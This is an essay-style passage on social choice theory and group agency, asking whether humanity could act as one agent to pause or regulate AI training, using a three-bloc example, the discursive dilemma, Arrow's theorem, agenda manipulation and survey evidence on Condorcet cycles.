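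To see how well real procedures might do, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country voted on how much to pollute. The researchers then altered how much individual citizens wanted pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new levels by treating each country as one agent. They compared these predictions with a forecast that nothing would change. When each country adopted its median vote, treating it as an agent reduced the error by 88.6%. The reduction was 95% under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a more elaborate procedure that charges voters for the effect of their votes on others. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the prediction was 9.3% worse than the forecast of no change.

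So the way people decide can affect how closely they resemble an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues intend the simulation only as a proof of concept, and some of its assumptions favour the countries. Countries have the same kind of utility function as citizens, and the winning level of pollution takes effect automatically, without any polluter having to obey.

They did not ask whether the world of five countries was itself an agent. We can adapt their equations to blocs A, B and C. Suppose each bloc chooses an amount of AI training, *q*, which brings it a benefit of 12*q* and costs it *q*². Each bloc also suffers a risk of *Q*², where *Q* is the world's total training. A bloc does best for itself, given what the others do, when 12 − 2*q* − 2*Q* = 0, or *q* = 6 − *Q*. Since the blocs are alike, *Q* = 3*q*, so each chooses 1.5 and the total is 4.5. Each ends up with 18 − 2.25 − 20.25 = −4.5. If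 each had chosen 0.6, the total would have been 1.8 and each would have ended up with 7.2 − 0.36 − 3.24 = 3.6, which is the best they could do together.

A single agent that wanted the best for the three blocs would therefore choose a total of 1.8, but the blocs choose 4.5. They behave instead like an agent that maximizes the sum of all three blocs' benefits minus their costs, but subtracts the risk *Q*² once instead of three times. That quantity is highest when each bloc chooses 1.5. The match holds even if we change how much each bloc wants to train, as long as all of them still do some training. On the causal account, the blocs therefore seem to count as one agent for interventions of this kind, but the agent's goal would be one that nobody has, and would leave out two thirds of the harm.

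Collective control therefore requires both that humanity be predictable as a single agent and that the goal that best explains its behaviour depend on what people want. For instance, if strong new evidence appeared that AI training was dangerous, the total amount of training would have to change roughly as people thought it should after considering the evidence together. At present, someone forecasting that amount would do better to study the United States, China and a few companies than humanity as a whole.

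### Bystanders, swimmers and soldiers

Suppose that humanity is not an agent now. Virginia Held argued in 1970 that people can sometimes be responsible for what they fail to do together, even if they have never met. In one of her cases, passengers in a subway carriage watch one man attack another, and could easily stop him if several of them acted. Held thinks we can blame them for not acting if it is obvious what to do. Even when it is not obvious, we can sometimes blame them for failing to organise themselves into a group that could decide, an idea that Doan describes as particularly influential.

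Schmid also discusses such strangers, and argues that the right kind of practical knowledge of what they should be doing together, rather than organisation, is central to collective agency. If he is right, French and others use the wrong criterion. But this would not help the three blocs much, because they disagree about whether they should pause.

Wringe makes a similar point about the whole world in his paper on the agency objection. He thinks that even on French's demanding view, it is hard to rule out in advance that the world's population could organise itself into an agent. One might object that forming an agent is an action, which only an existing agent could perform. Wringe answers that individuals create the group by what each of them does. If the objection were right, no group agent could ever have come into existence. In 1945, for example, one might have thought that the German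 people had a responsibility to hold members of the Nazi regime legally liable for their crimes. No individual German could do that, and perhaps no German collective agent existed that could. But individuals could help to build a state with just courts, which could then do it.

Being able to become an agent is not the same as being in control, just as a person who could learn to drive is not yet in control of a car. But even if humanity controls nothing today, it could still lose the ability to become an agent. If AI systems, or the dictator who owned them, made it permanently impossible for people to organise, humanity would lose its chance of ever being in control. Wringe (2025), in *What Can We Do?*, argues that people may appropriately feel a kind of collective regret about a harm that no existing agent could have prevented, provided that they could have formed an agent that would have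 prevented it.

A more direct reply to the sceptic is that people can do things jointly without forming an agent. Wringe imagines passengers on a sinking boat close to land. If those who can swim jump out, the boat will stay afloat and the crew can bring the others ashore. No swimmer can save the boat by jumping alone, but together they can, without a meeting or a plan. Wringe thinks it is far too generous to count any people who can do something together as a collective agent. In May 2017, for example, Theresa May and Jeremy Corbyn, who led rival parties in the British general election, could together make it a close contest without becoming an agent.

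Schwenkenbecher, in *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations*, likewise distinguishes group agents from groups that can act jointly without being agents. But as Wringe reports, Schwenkenbecher does not think humanity as a whole can have joint duties, because its members cannot coordinate properly. Wringe disagrees, as he does with Holly Lawford-Smith about the German army in 1940. Lawford-Smith says the soldiers could not have launched a coup against Hitler, since they had good reason to distrust one another and no effective way to coordinate. Wringe replies that they would have stopped him if each of them had tried in the right way, so there is a sense in which they could have. Felix Pinkert requires more for joint ability. In the simplest case, there must be exactly one salient way for the group to succeed, and each member must believe that her own part in it is necessary. Wringe rejects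 this belief condition as a test of what groups ought to do, because he doubts that the members' beliefs should always excuse the group.

Wringe may be right about obligation, but the sense in which the soldiers could have stopped Hitler is too weak for control. It would be odd to say that they controlled whether he stayed in power when each could expect to be shot if he rebelled alone. Each swimmer, by contrast, can see what to do and still gets to shore if she jumps and nobody else does, so the swimmers as a group could plausibly be said to control whether the boat sinks.

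A laboratory that pauses AI development while others continue puts itself at a disadvantage. A pause would therefore usually require an agreement between laboratories and someone to check that they keep it. These arrangements would already give the laboratories a good part of what a group needs to be an agent.

Chin and colleagues think that even a loose research community can set and achieve goals without a central authority. One of their examples is Nicolas Bourbaki, the name under which a group of mathematicians set out in the 1930s to reformulate modern mathematics. But the members of Bourbaki met regularly and criticised each other's drafts. Presumably they could also leave if they disliked the project, whereas people who disagree with humanity's policy on AI cannot leave humanity.

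### How much of the sceptical argument survives

The sceptic is right that humanity is not currently an agent and that nobody can decide for it whether to pause AI training. She also claims that a group can control something only by being an agent or having one act for it. This is false for the swimmers, but it is plausible for a pause, which would have to bind people who disagree and who would lose by stopping alone.

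The claim that only agents control things is more doubtful. A thermostat controls a room's temperature, but few people would call it an agent in any rich sense. Perhaps a society can also correct itself without any person or group deciding that it should.

If it cannot, humanity would probably have to become an agent before it could control AI, and it is unclear whether it could become one. The three blocs would need an aggregation rule that did not lead them to contradict themselves, and officials to carry out the result. They would also need to settle who belonged to the *demos*, the people entitled to take part in a democratic decision. A group of rulers could satisfy List and Pettit's conditions without consulting anyone else. The resulting agent might govern the whole world consistently, but most of humanity would still have no control over it.

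## Why majority judgments can contradict each other

The three blocs could try to settle the pause by majority vote. Suppose they vote on the reasons for a pause as well as on the pause itself:

- P: continuing to train the most capable AI models is seriously dangerous.
- Q: a pause can be verified, so that inspectors would catch a laboratory that went on training.
- R: the world should pause.

Everyone agrees that R holds exactly when P and Q both hold, because there is no point in stopping something harmless, and a pause that nobody could check would only help cheats. For simplicity, suppose also that the members of each bloc agree with one another.

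| | P: dangerous | Q: verifiable | R: pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc A | yes | yes | yes |
| Bloc B | yes | no | no |
| Bloc C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each bloc's views are consistent. B thinks continuing is dangerous but expects cheating, while C trusts the inspectors but sees no danger. Yet majorities hold that continuing is dangerous, that a pause can be verified and that the world should not pause. Together, these judgments contradict what everyone agrees about R.

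This is a discursive dilemma. It arises because different majorities accept P and Q. A and B accept P, A and C accept Q, and only A, with a third of the world's people, accepts both.

The conflict can be worse when a decision depends on more reasons. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to make the sacrifice only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these reasons, so all three vote against the sacrifice even though a majority accepts each reason for it.

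### From the courtroom to a theorem

The problem first attracted attention in law. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described a three-judge court that must find a defendant liable exactly when there was a valid contract and he broke it. If the judges vote as the blocs do, the defendant wins when they vote directly on liability, but loses when they vote on the two issues and apply the law to the results. They called this the *doctrinal paradox*. Pettit (2001), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, gave it the more general name *discursive dilemma* because any group that bases its judgments on reasons can run into it, even without a legal doctrine to apply.

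In *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory*, Mongin (2012) thinks that the two names stand for different problems. The doctrinal paradox is a clash between two methods of reaching a verdict. The discursive dilemma is a contradiction within one set of collective judgments, including the rule that connects the reasons with the verdict. The difference matters for the pause because judges have to accept the law of contract, but the blocs need not agree that R depends on P and Q in this way. Some people, for instance, might want a pause even if nobody could verify it.

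One might suspect that majority voting is simply a bad rule for connected questions. List and Pettit proved that the trouble goes much further. They consider two or more people who judge a set of propositions containing at least P, Q, "P and Q" and the negation of "P and Q". In the case of the pause, R can stand for "P and Q". Each person's judgments meet three conditions of rationality:

- *Completeness*: for every proposition in the set, she accepts either it or its negation.
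- *Consistency*: she never accepts both a proposition and its negation.
- *Deductive closure*: if the propositions she accepts imply another one in the set, she accepts that one too.

List and Pettit ask for an aggregation rule with these properties:

- *Universal domain*: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual judgments that meet the three conditions.
- *Anonymity*: the result stays the same if people exchange their judgments with one another, so nobody's opinion has special weight.
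- *Systematicity*: whether the group accepts a proposition depends only on which people accept it, and depends on this in the same way for every proposition.

The theorem is that no aggregation rule with universal domain, anonymity and systematicity always produces collective judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed.

The table contains most of the proof. Two blocs accept P, two accept Q and two accept not-R. Anonymity means that only the number of supporters matters, and systematicity means that propositions with equal support get the same treatment, so the group must accept all three or none of them. Accepting all three is inconsistent, because P and Q together imply R. If the group accepts none, completeness requires it to accept R, since it has not accepted not-R. But R implies P, which it has also not accepted. Both options therefore fail, and the argument does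 not depend on two out of three being a majority.

We can extend the proof to any larger odd number of people by adding pairs in which one member accepts P, Q and R and the other rejects all three. Each pair adds one supporter to P, one to Q and one to not-R, so all three keep equal majorities. With an even number of people, half might accept R and half reject it, and the group would then have to accept both R and not-R, or neither.

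Systematicity is the condition most open to doubt. Mongin thinks it has no moral standing and that its only advantages are technical. It seems odd that the world must treat a judgment about danger exactly like a judgment about inspectors just because equally many people accept them. Later theorems therefore changed the conditions. Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees replaced anonymity with the much weaker requirement that no single person dictate the result, and the impossibility remained. Others replaced systematicity with *independence*, which lets the group use different rules for different propositions, as long as its judgment on each one depends only on what people think of that proposition. The impossibility still holds if the propositions have rich enough logical connections and the group must follow unanimous opinion. Mongin describes how several theorists, including Klaus Nehring and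 Clemens Puppe, worked out exactly which sets of propositions force the group into something like rule by one person or a few.

The connections among P, Q and R are loose enough that the world would never contradict itself if it counted each of them as false unless everyone accepted it. This works because everyone accepts R exactly when everyone accepts both P and Q. But any bloc could then veto a pause, and on the votes in the table the world would officially deny that continuing was dangerous, although two thirds of its people think it is.

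A better-known theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow concerns preferences among three or more options. In a later paper with the same main title, *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2004) compare the two results and find that neither follows straightforwardly from the other.

### Ways out for the three blocs

The blocs can avoid contradiction by giving up one of the theorem's conditions. They could vote only on P and Q and derive R from the results, which would produce a pause. List calls this the *premise-based procedure* in *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*. It gives up systematicity, since the result for R no longer depends on what people think of R, and it imposes a pause that two thirds of the world's people reject.

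Those people might not vote honestly if they foresaw this result. B believes P, but if it votes no on P, then P fails and there is no pause. C can do the same by voting no on Q. If all voters care mainly about the outcome, they do best to vote for every reason if they want the pause and against every reason if they don't. List notes that the premise-based procedure then always gives the same decision as a direct vote on R. The world would not pause, and anyone reading the votes would wrongly conclude that most people saw no danger and thought a pause could not be verified. Changing the procedure may not help much. List and Franz Dietrich proved that when people also vote on how the conclusion depends on the reasons, some manipulation is possible under any procedure that handles all combinations of views, treats voters equally, follows unanimous opinion and always gives complete and consistent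 results.

Or the blocs could vote only on R and keep their reasons private. Under this *conclusion-based procedure*, the world does not pause. Nobody can gain by misreporting her view, but the world then has no position on P or Q. If inspection methods improved the following year, nobody could work out from the vote whether the world now had reason to pause.

The two procedures also tend to lead to different mistakes. When a decision requires several conditions to hold, as here, voting on the conclusion leads to fewer wrong approvals but more wrong rejections than voting on each condition. Someone who would rather risk a needless pause than a dangerous training run therefore has some reason to prefer voting on the conclusion.

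A third possibility is to require more than a simple majority. If there are *k* propositions, counting each together with its negation as one, the group can avoid contradiction by accepting only what more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members accept. For the pause, *k* is 3, so a proposition needs the support of more than two thirds of the members. Fewer than a third then reject any proposition that the group accepts. Even if different people dissent each time, they can't add up to the whole group, so at least one person accepts everything that the group accepts. The group's judgments are therefore consistent, because that person's judgments are.

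In the table, exactly two thirds accept P, exactly two thirds accept Q and exactly two thirds reject R. That is not quite enough, so the world decides nothing. Deciding nothing is not neutral, because laboratories carry on training in the meantime. A high threshold can also fail to protect the majority. Suppose that out of every 100 people, 40 accept both P and Q, 30 accept only P and 30 accept only Q. P and Q pass with 70 supporters each. If the group accepts what follows from its own judgments, it must pause, although 60 of the 100 oppose a pause.

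Another method is to vote on the propositions one at a time and let earlier results bind later ones. The blocs never contradict themselves, but the outcome depends on the order of the propositions.

| Order of votes | Collective view | Majority overruled |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q before R | dangerous, verifiable, pause | on R |
| P and R before Q | dangerous, not verifiable, no pause | on Q |
| Q and R before P | not dangerous, verifiable, no pause | on P |

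Each order overrules one majority, so whoever chooses the order chooses which majority is overruled. List and Pettit point out that people disagree about which propositions are the reasons, so a rule of putting reasons before conclusions would not settle the order. An engineer might begin with whether a pause can be verified. A diplomat who is sure that the world should not pause might start from that view and conclude that either the danger or the inspectors must be overrated.

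The blocs could keep majority voting on all three propositions if their opinions were what List calls *unidimensionally aligned*. This means that we can line people up from left to right so that, for every proposition, those who accept it all stand to one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of people, the majority then agrees with the person in the middle on every proposition, so its judgments are consistent if hers are. The blocs can't be lined up this way. C is alone in its vote on P, so it would have to stand at one end. B would have to stand at an end because of Q, and A because of R, but a line has only two ends. If C rejected Q, the blocs could stand in the order A, B, C, and the majority would share B's view that AI is dangerous but a pause can't be verified. This solution gives up universal domain, because it works only when people's opinions happen to line up, which nobody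 can guarantee.

Finally, the blocs could defer to a few people. If the world adopted A's judgments, its view would be complete and consistent, but it would give up anonymity. List and Pettit mention a milder version, in which someone has authority to decide only when the votes conflict, and members can appeal. They compare this with company directors, whom the shareholders can overrule. A small deciding body does not guarantee consistency, however, because a panel of three experts that votes by majority on each question could split exactly as the blocs do.

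List and Pettit also consider letting the group hold contradictory judgments or decline to draw conclusions from what it accepts. They reject both options because such judgments could hardly guide action.

### Overriding a majority to stay coherent

In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) argues that any group with a lasting purpose will face this choice, even if it never votes on reasons, because its past decisions come to serve as reasons. For example, suppose a political party votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it votes on whether to spend more on everything else. One member wants to pay for defence by cutting other spending, another wants to cut defence to pay for other things, and a third wants to raise taxes and spend more on both. Each member's budget is workable, but a different majority forms on each question, and together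 they reject higher taxes while supporting more spending of both kinds, which is unworkable.

The party can't announce all three policies without being ridiculed. It could break one of its earlier promises, but if it did so every time, nobody would believe its promises. Pettit concludes that it must sometimes let its earlier judgments settle a new question, whatever most members now think. He calls this *collectivising reason*. The group holds itself as a whole to standards of consistency, rather than just relying on each member to be consistent.

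Collectivising reason makes a group more effective and also lets outsiders argue with it. Suppose a laboratory or a frightened citizen asks the world why it has not paused AI development. If the world has only counted votes on each proposition, it has no sensible answer, because the reasons it officially accepts support a pause. A group that collectivises reason can give grounds for its decision, and critics can hold it to them.

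Pettit does not think that votes on reasons must always override votes on the conclusion. In another of his examples, taken from Kornhauser and Sager, a defendant should have a new trial if the first court used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced him to confess. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. A majority therefore rejects each ground, but two of the three judges think he should have a new trial. Pettit agrees that refusing him one would be implausible, and suggests, among other options, that the court revise one of its judgments about the grounds. A group whose majority judgments conflict must overrule at least one of them to be coherent, but the need for coherence does not determine which one.

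Contradictory majority judgments cause problems when the world acts on each of them. Having accepted P, it might make laboratories insure themselves against catastrophe, and having accepted Q, it might pay thousands of inspectors to verify a pause, even though it had decided not to pause. If the world acts only on its decision about the pause, the contradiction may not matter, because the laboratories either stop or they don't. Kornhauser and Sager (2004) describe Pettit as wanting to "personify" political communities, and one may doubt whether humanity needs to be as coherent as a sensible person.

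No procedure that treats everyone equally can guarantee that humanity's judgments will both be coherent and follow the majority on every issue. If collective control required both, no procedure could be relied on to provide it. But it seems too strict to say that humanity has lost control whenever most people oppose a decision. Under the premise-based procedure, the blocs' judgments still determine whether there is a pause, since there would be none if A stopped believing in the danger. It is harder to answer B and C, who may accept that somebody has to give way but ask why it should be them. Logic doesn't settle that question. If the procedure was adopted before anyone knew how the votes would fall, at least it was not chosen in order to defeat them.

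### How often the votes would conflict

How much the theorem matters in practice depends on how often votes like those in the table occur. List gives two estimates for decisions with two reasons. The first assumes that each person is equally likely to accept both reasons, only P, only Q or neither. In a large group, P and Q then each get a majority about half the time, independently of each other, so both pass about a quarter of the time. When they do, R almost certainly fails, because only about a quarter of the people accept both. The frequency of conflict therefore approaches 25%. The second estimate assumes that every possible division of opinion is equally likely, and the frequency then approaches 12.5%. Under the same two assumptions, cyclical majorities among three candidates, a more famous defect of voting, occur about 9% and 7% of the time.

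If 60% of people accept P and 60% accept Q, and the two opinions are unrelated, only 36% accept both, even though a majority accepts each. Such conflicts arise more easily when a proposal has to meet more conditions. With four unrelated conditions, each accepted by 80% of people, only 41% accept all four. In an electorate of billions, a conflict would be practically certain under these assumptions. The figures don't come from observing voters, whose opinions are seldom so evenly spread.

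Majority judgments don't always conflict. If most people think that a pause can't be verified, R fails whichever way they vote. People's opinions on different propositions also tend to be correlated. Those who fear AI may be more inclined to believe that a pause would work, perhaps because they would like it to. If the 60% who accept P are the same people as the 60% who accept Q, a majority wants the pause as well. Conflicts have occurred in practice, at least in courts. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* studies how later cases treated decisions in which the US Supreme Court faced a discursive dilemma. How likely a conflict would be in a world vote on AI is an empirical question, and the answer could change with the wording of the propositions.

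### Whether discussion would help

Discussion might bring people's views into line before they vote. It would be enough for them to disagree along a single dimension. List cites some evidence that deliberation can structure people's preferences in this way, although he warns that this depends on how far apart they were to begin with. His evidence does not concern judgments on connected propositions. List and Pettit also refer to Cass Sunstein's work on group polarisation, the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme when they talk among themselves.

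Successful discussion can even create the problem. Suppose that C at first rejects P, Q and R. The majority then thinks that AI is dangerous, that a pause can't be verified and that the world should not pause, which is consistent. Engineers then demonstrate a new inspection method, which convinces C, but not B, that a pause can be verified. C has changed its mind for a good reason, but the blocs now hold the positions shown in the table, so the majority judgments contradict each other.

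Talking might at least make people more honest. List mentions that they may risk being caught if they misreport their views in front of others, and that they may come to think more about the group's interests than their own. He leaves open how far we can rely on either effect.

### Deciding without agreed reasons

Most large publics never vote on reasons. People can settle what to do without settling why, and Sunstein calls such agreements *incompletely theorised*. In one of List's examples, every legislator wants to protect a natural habitat, some for science, some for religion and some for tourism. A majority would reject each of these reasons if the legislature voted on it, so a vote on the reasons would defeat a policy that everyone supports. Pettit concedes that an electorate can rarely agree on which considerations are relevant, and that in an electorate it may be enough for each individual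 to be consistent.

The political philosopher John Rawls took an intermediate position. He thought citizens should justify fundamental political decisions with reasons that people with different religions and philosophies could share. This may make decisions easier to accept, but it does not remove the dilemma, because people can agree on which reasons count and still disagree about whether they hold. Moen (2018) argues that the majority voting Rawls proposes would not let a group judge connected propositions consistently.

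I see no strong case for making humanity agree on its reasons for a single decision, but an AI policy would need many decisions over many years. Suppose the world votes for a pause without saying why. Some people want it because they fear AI, others to protect their jobs, and others to let poorer countries catch up. If researchers then find a convincing way to make AI safe, officials can't tell from the vote whether to end the pause. They can reasonably ask everyone again if the question is simple and there is time, but not about every training run that might count as a breach. They will need reasons to decide those cases, and if the public hasn't supplied any, they will have to choose their own.

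## Why majority preferences can fail to settle a choice

The three blocs could set aside their reasons and vote only on what to do. This works well when there are two options. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is then the only procedure that gives a result for every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds to changes of mind, so that one changed vote breaks a tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* presents this as one of the main formal arguments for majority rule.

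But the world has more than two options. Besides pausing or allowing unrestricted development, governments could license development, so that a laboratory may train a very capable model only with an inspector's approval. Suppose the blocs rank the three options like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc A | pause | licensed | unrestricted |
| Bloc B | licensed | unrestricted | pause |
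| Bloc C | unrestricted | pause | licensed |

Each of these rankings is understandable. A is afraid of AI and wants as little of it as possible. B expects its laboratories to get licences and would hate to stop. C is behind and wants to catch up, but it would rather everyone stopped than see licences go to laboratories that are already ahead.

A and C prefer a pause to licensed development, A and B prefer licensed to unrestricted development, and B and C prefer unrestricted development to a pause. So each option loses to another by two votes to one. This is Condorcet's paradox, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. There is no *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats each of the others in a head-to-head vote. The majorities here conflict over which option is better, whereas in the discursive dilemma they contradicted one another about what is true.

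Committees often deal with three options by voting on two of them and then putting the winner against the third. If everyone votes honestly, the results are as follows:

| First vote | Winner | Final vote against | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| pause or licensed | pause | unrestricted | unrestricted |
| licensed or unrestricted | licensed | pause | pause |
| unrestricted or pause | unrestricted | licensed | licensed |

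The option introduced last wins, so a chair who knows the rankings can get any of the three outcomes without voting or lying. This is *agenda control*, power over an outcome gained by choosing which options are put forward and in what order.

Voting repeatedly would not help the blocs settle on a policy either. If they adopted licences, A and C would want to replace them with a pause, and once they had paused, B and C would want to end the pause. A policy that changed every year might be worse for everybody than keeping any one of the three.

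### Arrow's theorem

The problem may be voting on options two at a time. Jean-Charles de Borda, a contemporary of Condorcet, proposed giving each option points for its place in each voter's ranking. With three options, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place 0. This method never produces a cycle, but in this case it gives a three-way tie.

In 1951 Arrow asked whether any procedure at all would do. He considered procedures that turn individuals' rankings into one collective ranking, and laid down conditions that a good one might satisfy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives them in what is now their standard form:

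- *Unrestricted domain*: the procedure works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- *Social ordering*: the result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: how the collective ranking compares two options depends only on how individuals compare those two.
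- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no single person whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows.

Arrow proved that no procedure satisfies all five conditions when there are at least three options and a finite number of people greater than one.

The proof uses *decisive coalitions*, which are sets of participants whose agreement is enough to fix the collective choice. In Arrow's setting, a coalition is decisive if, whenever all its members prefer one option to another, the collective ranking puts that option higher, whatever anyone else wants. Weak Pareto implies that humanity as a whole is a decisive coalition. The proof then shows that every decisive coalition with more than one member contains a smaller one.

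We first show that a coalition that can get its way on one pair of options when everyone else is opposed can get its way on every pair. Suppose coalition A can impose a pause over licensed development when everyone else prefers licences. Let A's members rank the options as in the table, and let everyone else put licensed development above the other two. The collective ranking puts a pause above licensed development because A can impose it, and licensed above unrestricted development because everyone agrees on it. To avoid a cycle, it must also put a pause above unrestricted development. By independence, the collective ranking of those two options depends only on how each person ranks them, and we have assumed nothing about how people outside A do so. A can therefore impose a pause over unrestricted development whatever the others think. Similar steps extend A's power to every pair.

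Now suppose that A and B together are a decisive coalition, and that everyone has the rankings in the table. Since A and B both prefer licensed to unrestricted development, the collective ranking does as well. There are two possibilities:

1. The collective ranking puts licensed development above a pause. Only B wants this, so B has got its way against everyone else.
2. It puts a pause at least level with licensed development, and therefore above unrestricted development. Only A wants this, so A has got its way against everyone else.

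By independence, the same bloc would win whenever people divided in the same way over that pair, so by the previous step it is decisive on its own. We can split that bloc in two and repeat the argument until the decisive bloc contains only one person, who is a dictator.

Critics question independence more often than any other condition. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, give an example that can be adapted to the pause. Out of every 100 people, 60 rank a pause first, licensed development second and unrestricted development third. The other 40 rank licensed development first, unrestricted development second and a pause third. A pause beats each of the other options by 60 votes to 40. But under Borda's method, licensed development wins with 140 points, against 120 for a pause and 40 for unrestricted development. If unrestricted development were taken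 off the ballot, a pause would win by 60 points to 40. So under Borda's method, whether the world pauses depends on whether the ballot includes an option that nobody ranks first.

That looks like a defect, and it gives power to whoever draws up the ballot. A defender of Borda's method can reply that the extra option provides evidence of how strongly voters feel. The minority ranks a pause below even unrestricted development, which suggests that it strongly dislikes a pause, while the majority may not mind licences very much. Arrow himself called his conditions value judgments and recognised that a good procedure need not always meet them all.

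### False votes and long agendas

In the first of the three orders of voting, A gets the result it likes least. It can avoid this if, in the first vote, it votes for licences instead of a pause, its first choice. Licences then win that vote and beat unrestricted development in the next, so A gets its second choice.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that this problem is very general. Their theorem covers rules that pick a single winner from the voters' rankings without using chance. If voters may submit any ranking and at least three options can win, either one voter always gets her favourite among those options or, in some situation, a voter could get a result she prefers by submitting a false ranking. The theorem does not imply that such situations are common, or that the voter would recognise one. A single citizen among billions hardly ever has this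 opportunity, though a bloc that casts all its votes together has it much more often.

A theorem by the political scientist Richard McKelvey applies to policies that vary by degrees in two or more respects, such as how much computing power a laboratory may use and how much of its profit it must share with poorer countries. In the basic version, each voter has an ideal policy and prefers whatever is closer to it. If every policy loses to some other by majority vote, then a suitable agenda, or series of votes, can lead from any policy to any other, with a majority preferring each new policy to the last. Barbaro and Kurella explain that avoiding this requires voters' ideals to be arranged symmetrically around a central point, which is very unlikely in a national election.

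A series of majority votes can turn a nearly equal division of money into a very unequal one. Suppose the blocs share 100 billion dollars of revenue from AI, with 34 for A and 33 each for B and C. B and C would both vote for a split that gives A nothing and each of them 50. A and B would then vote for 10 for A, 90 for B and 0 for C, after which A and C would vote for 99 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. A clear majority gains at every step, and A ends up with nearly all the money.

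The chair can also get a result that every bloc thinks is worse than another option. Suppose there is a fourth option, licences with a useless extra form, which every bloc ranks just below ordinary licences. The blocs first choose between ordinary licences and a pause, and the pause wins. Unrestricted development then beats the pause. Finally, licences with the useless form beat unrestricted development, because A and B still prefer those to no restrictions. All three blocs would have preferred licences without the form.

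These examples depend on voters who do not look ahead. If B had foreseen the last division of the money, it would have rejected the first. McKelvey proved that the paths exist, but his proof doesn't show that anyone will follow them. Still, we should worry about who decides which options reach the voters, and when, about as much as we worry about who counts the votes.

### Riker and the will of the people

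In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), William Riker used these results to argue against populism, by which he meant the view that a government ought to do what the people want, because people are free when their own will is law. He argued that voting could not reveal such a will, for two main reasons.

Different reasonable voting rules can pick different winners from the same preferences, as in the example with 60 and 40 people. If majorities support a pause while Borda's method favours licences, we need a reason to call one of them what the people really want. Riker thought no rule was clearly the right one.

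Riker also thought that we usually can't tell an honest result from a manipulated one. We see how people vote but not what they prefer, so even if a pause wins, it may have won because some people voted against their real preferences or because the chair arranged the agenda to favor it. He concluded that voting results have no meaning as expressions of a popular will. He still thought democracy was worth having, for a more modest reason that he called liberal: elections let people remove officials from time to time, which restrains officials even if the votes don't express any coherent wish.

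If Riker is right, asking AI companies to obey the will of humanity makes no sense, even if every person on earth votes. At most, people might be able to dismiss whoever is in charge.

Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn objected in *Democracy and Social Choice* (1986) that Riker's argument also threatens the kind of democracy he wanted to keep. If election results are arbitrary, voters may dismiss good officials as easily as bad ones, and officials then have little reason to behave well. Coleman and Ferejohn also took seriously the idea that a vote is evidence about which policy is right by some independent standard. On that view, a cycle leaves us with poor evidence, but there may still be a right policy.

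One of Riker's historical examples was the US House of Representatives' 1956 vote on federal money for schools, which he argued was affected by a cycle. An amendment would have denied the money to segregated schools. On Riker's account, a majority preferred the amended bill to the original, a majority preferred the original to no bill, and a majority preferred no bill to the amended one. The House passed the amendment and then rejected the amended bill, which is evidence for the first and third of these majorities. Riker had to infer that a majority preferred the original bill to none. If most members would have rejected the original bill too, there was no cycle, and having no bill was what the majority wanted.

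In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Gerry Mackie re-examined Riker's cases and argued that the evidence did not establish the cycles Riker claimed to find. Riker rarely had people's full rankings, so he reconstructed them from a few votes, and other plausible reconstructions contain no cycle. This makes it harder to argue that cycles have often decided what governments do. It does not refute Arrow, who proved only that cycles are possible under majority rule and that every other procedure has some defect too.

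### How often majorities go round in circles

Surveys avoid part of the difficulty because they ask about several options and respondents have little to gain by lying. Barbaro and Kurella used surveys taken after 253 national elections in 59 countries between 1996 and 2021. More than 420,000 respondents rated how much they liked at least one party or candidate on an eleven-point scale. Barbaro and Kurella turned these ratings into rankings and worked out who would have won each head-to-head contest.

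They found no Condorcet paradox in any of the 212 parliamentary elections. They found one among the 41 presidential elections, in Peru in 2011, but it disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups. To account for sampling error, they redrew each sample 10,000 times. In 198 of the parliamentary elections, none of the redrawn samples contained a cycle. Even when they checked every set of three parties or candidates, including parties and candidates with no chance of winning, only 0.06% of the sets formed cycles, compared with about 9% for random rankings.

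Actual ballots show a similar pattern. *BallotRank* (2026) reports that all but two of 538 American elections in which voters ranked the candidates had a Condorcet winner, an option that beats each of the others head-to-head. So did 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections, but only about 74% of 22,309 polls on a free website. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), which covers sports results and other rankings as well as politics, found a Condorcet winner in 86% of cases, but in only 37% of its rankings of cities. The cases without one are not all cycles, because some options tied. In 28% of the city rankings, an option never lost but tied with at least one other.

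There are a few possible cycles in politics. *Trump, Condorcet and Borda* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2016) suggests that Republican voters' preferences among Jeb Bush, Ted Cruz and Scott Walker may have formed one in 2015. The field was unusually crowded, and cycles become more likely as the number of options grows.

The main explanation for why cycles are rare is that political preferences have some structure. The economist Duncan Black showed that a cycle cannot arise if preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that we can arrange the options along a line so that each voter likes them less and less as she moves away from her favourite in either direction. With an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite then beats every other option. With three options, preferences are single-peaked only if one option is nobody's last choice, so that it can be placed in the middle.

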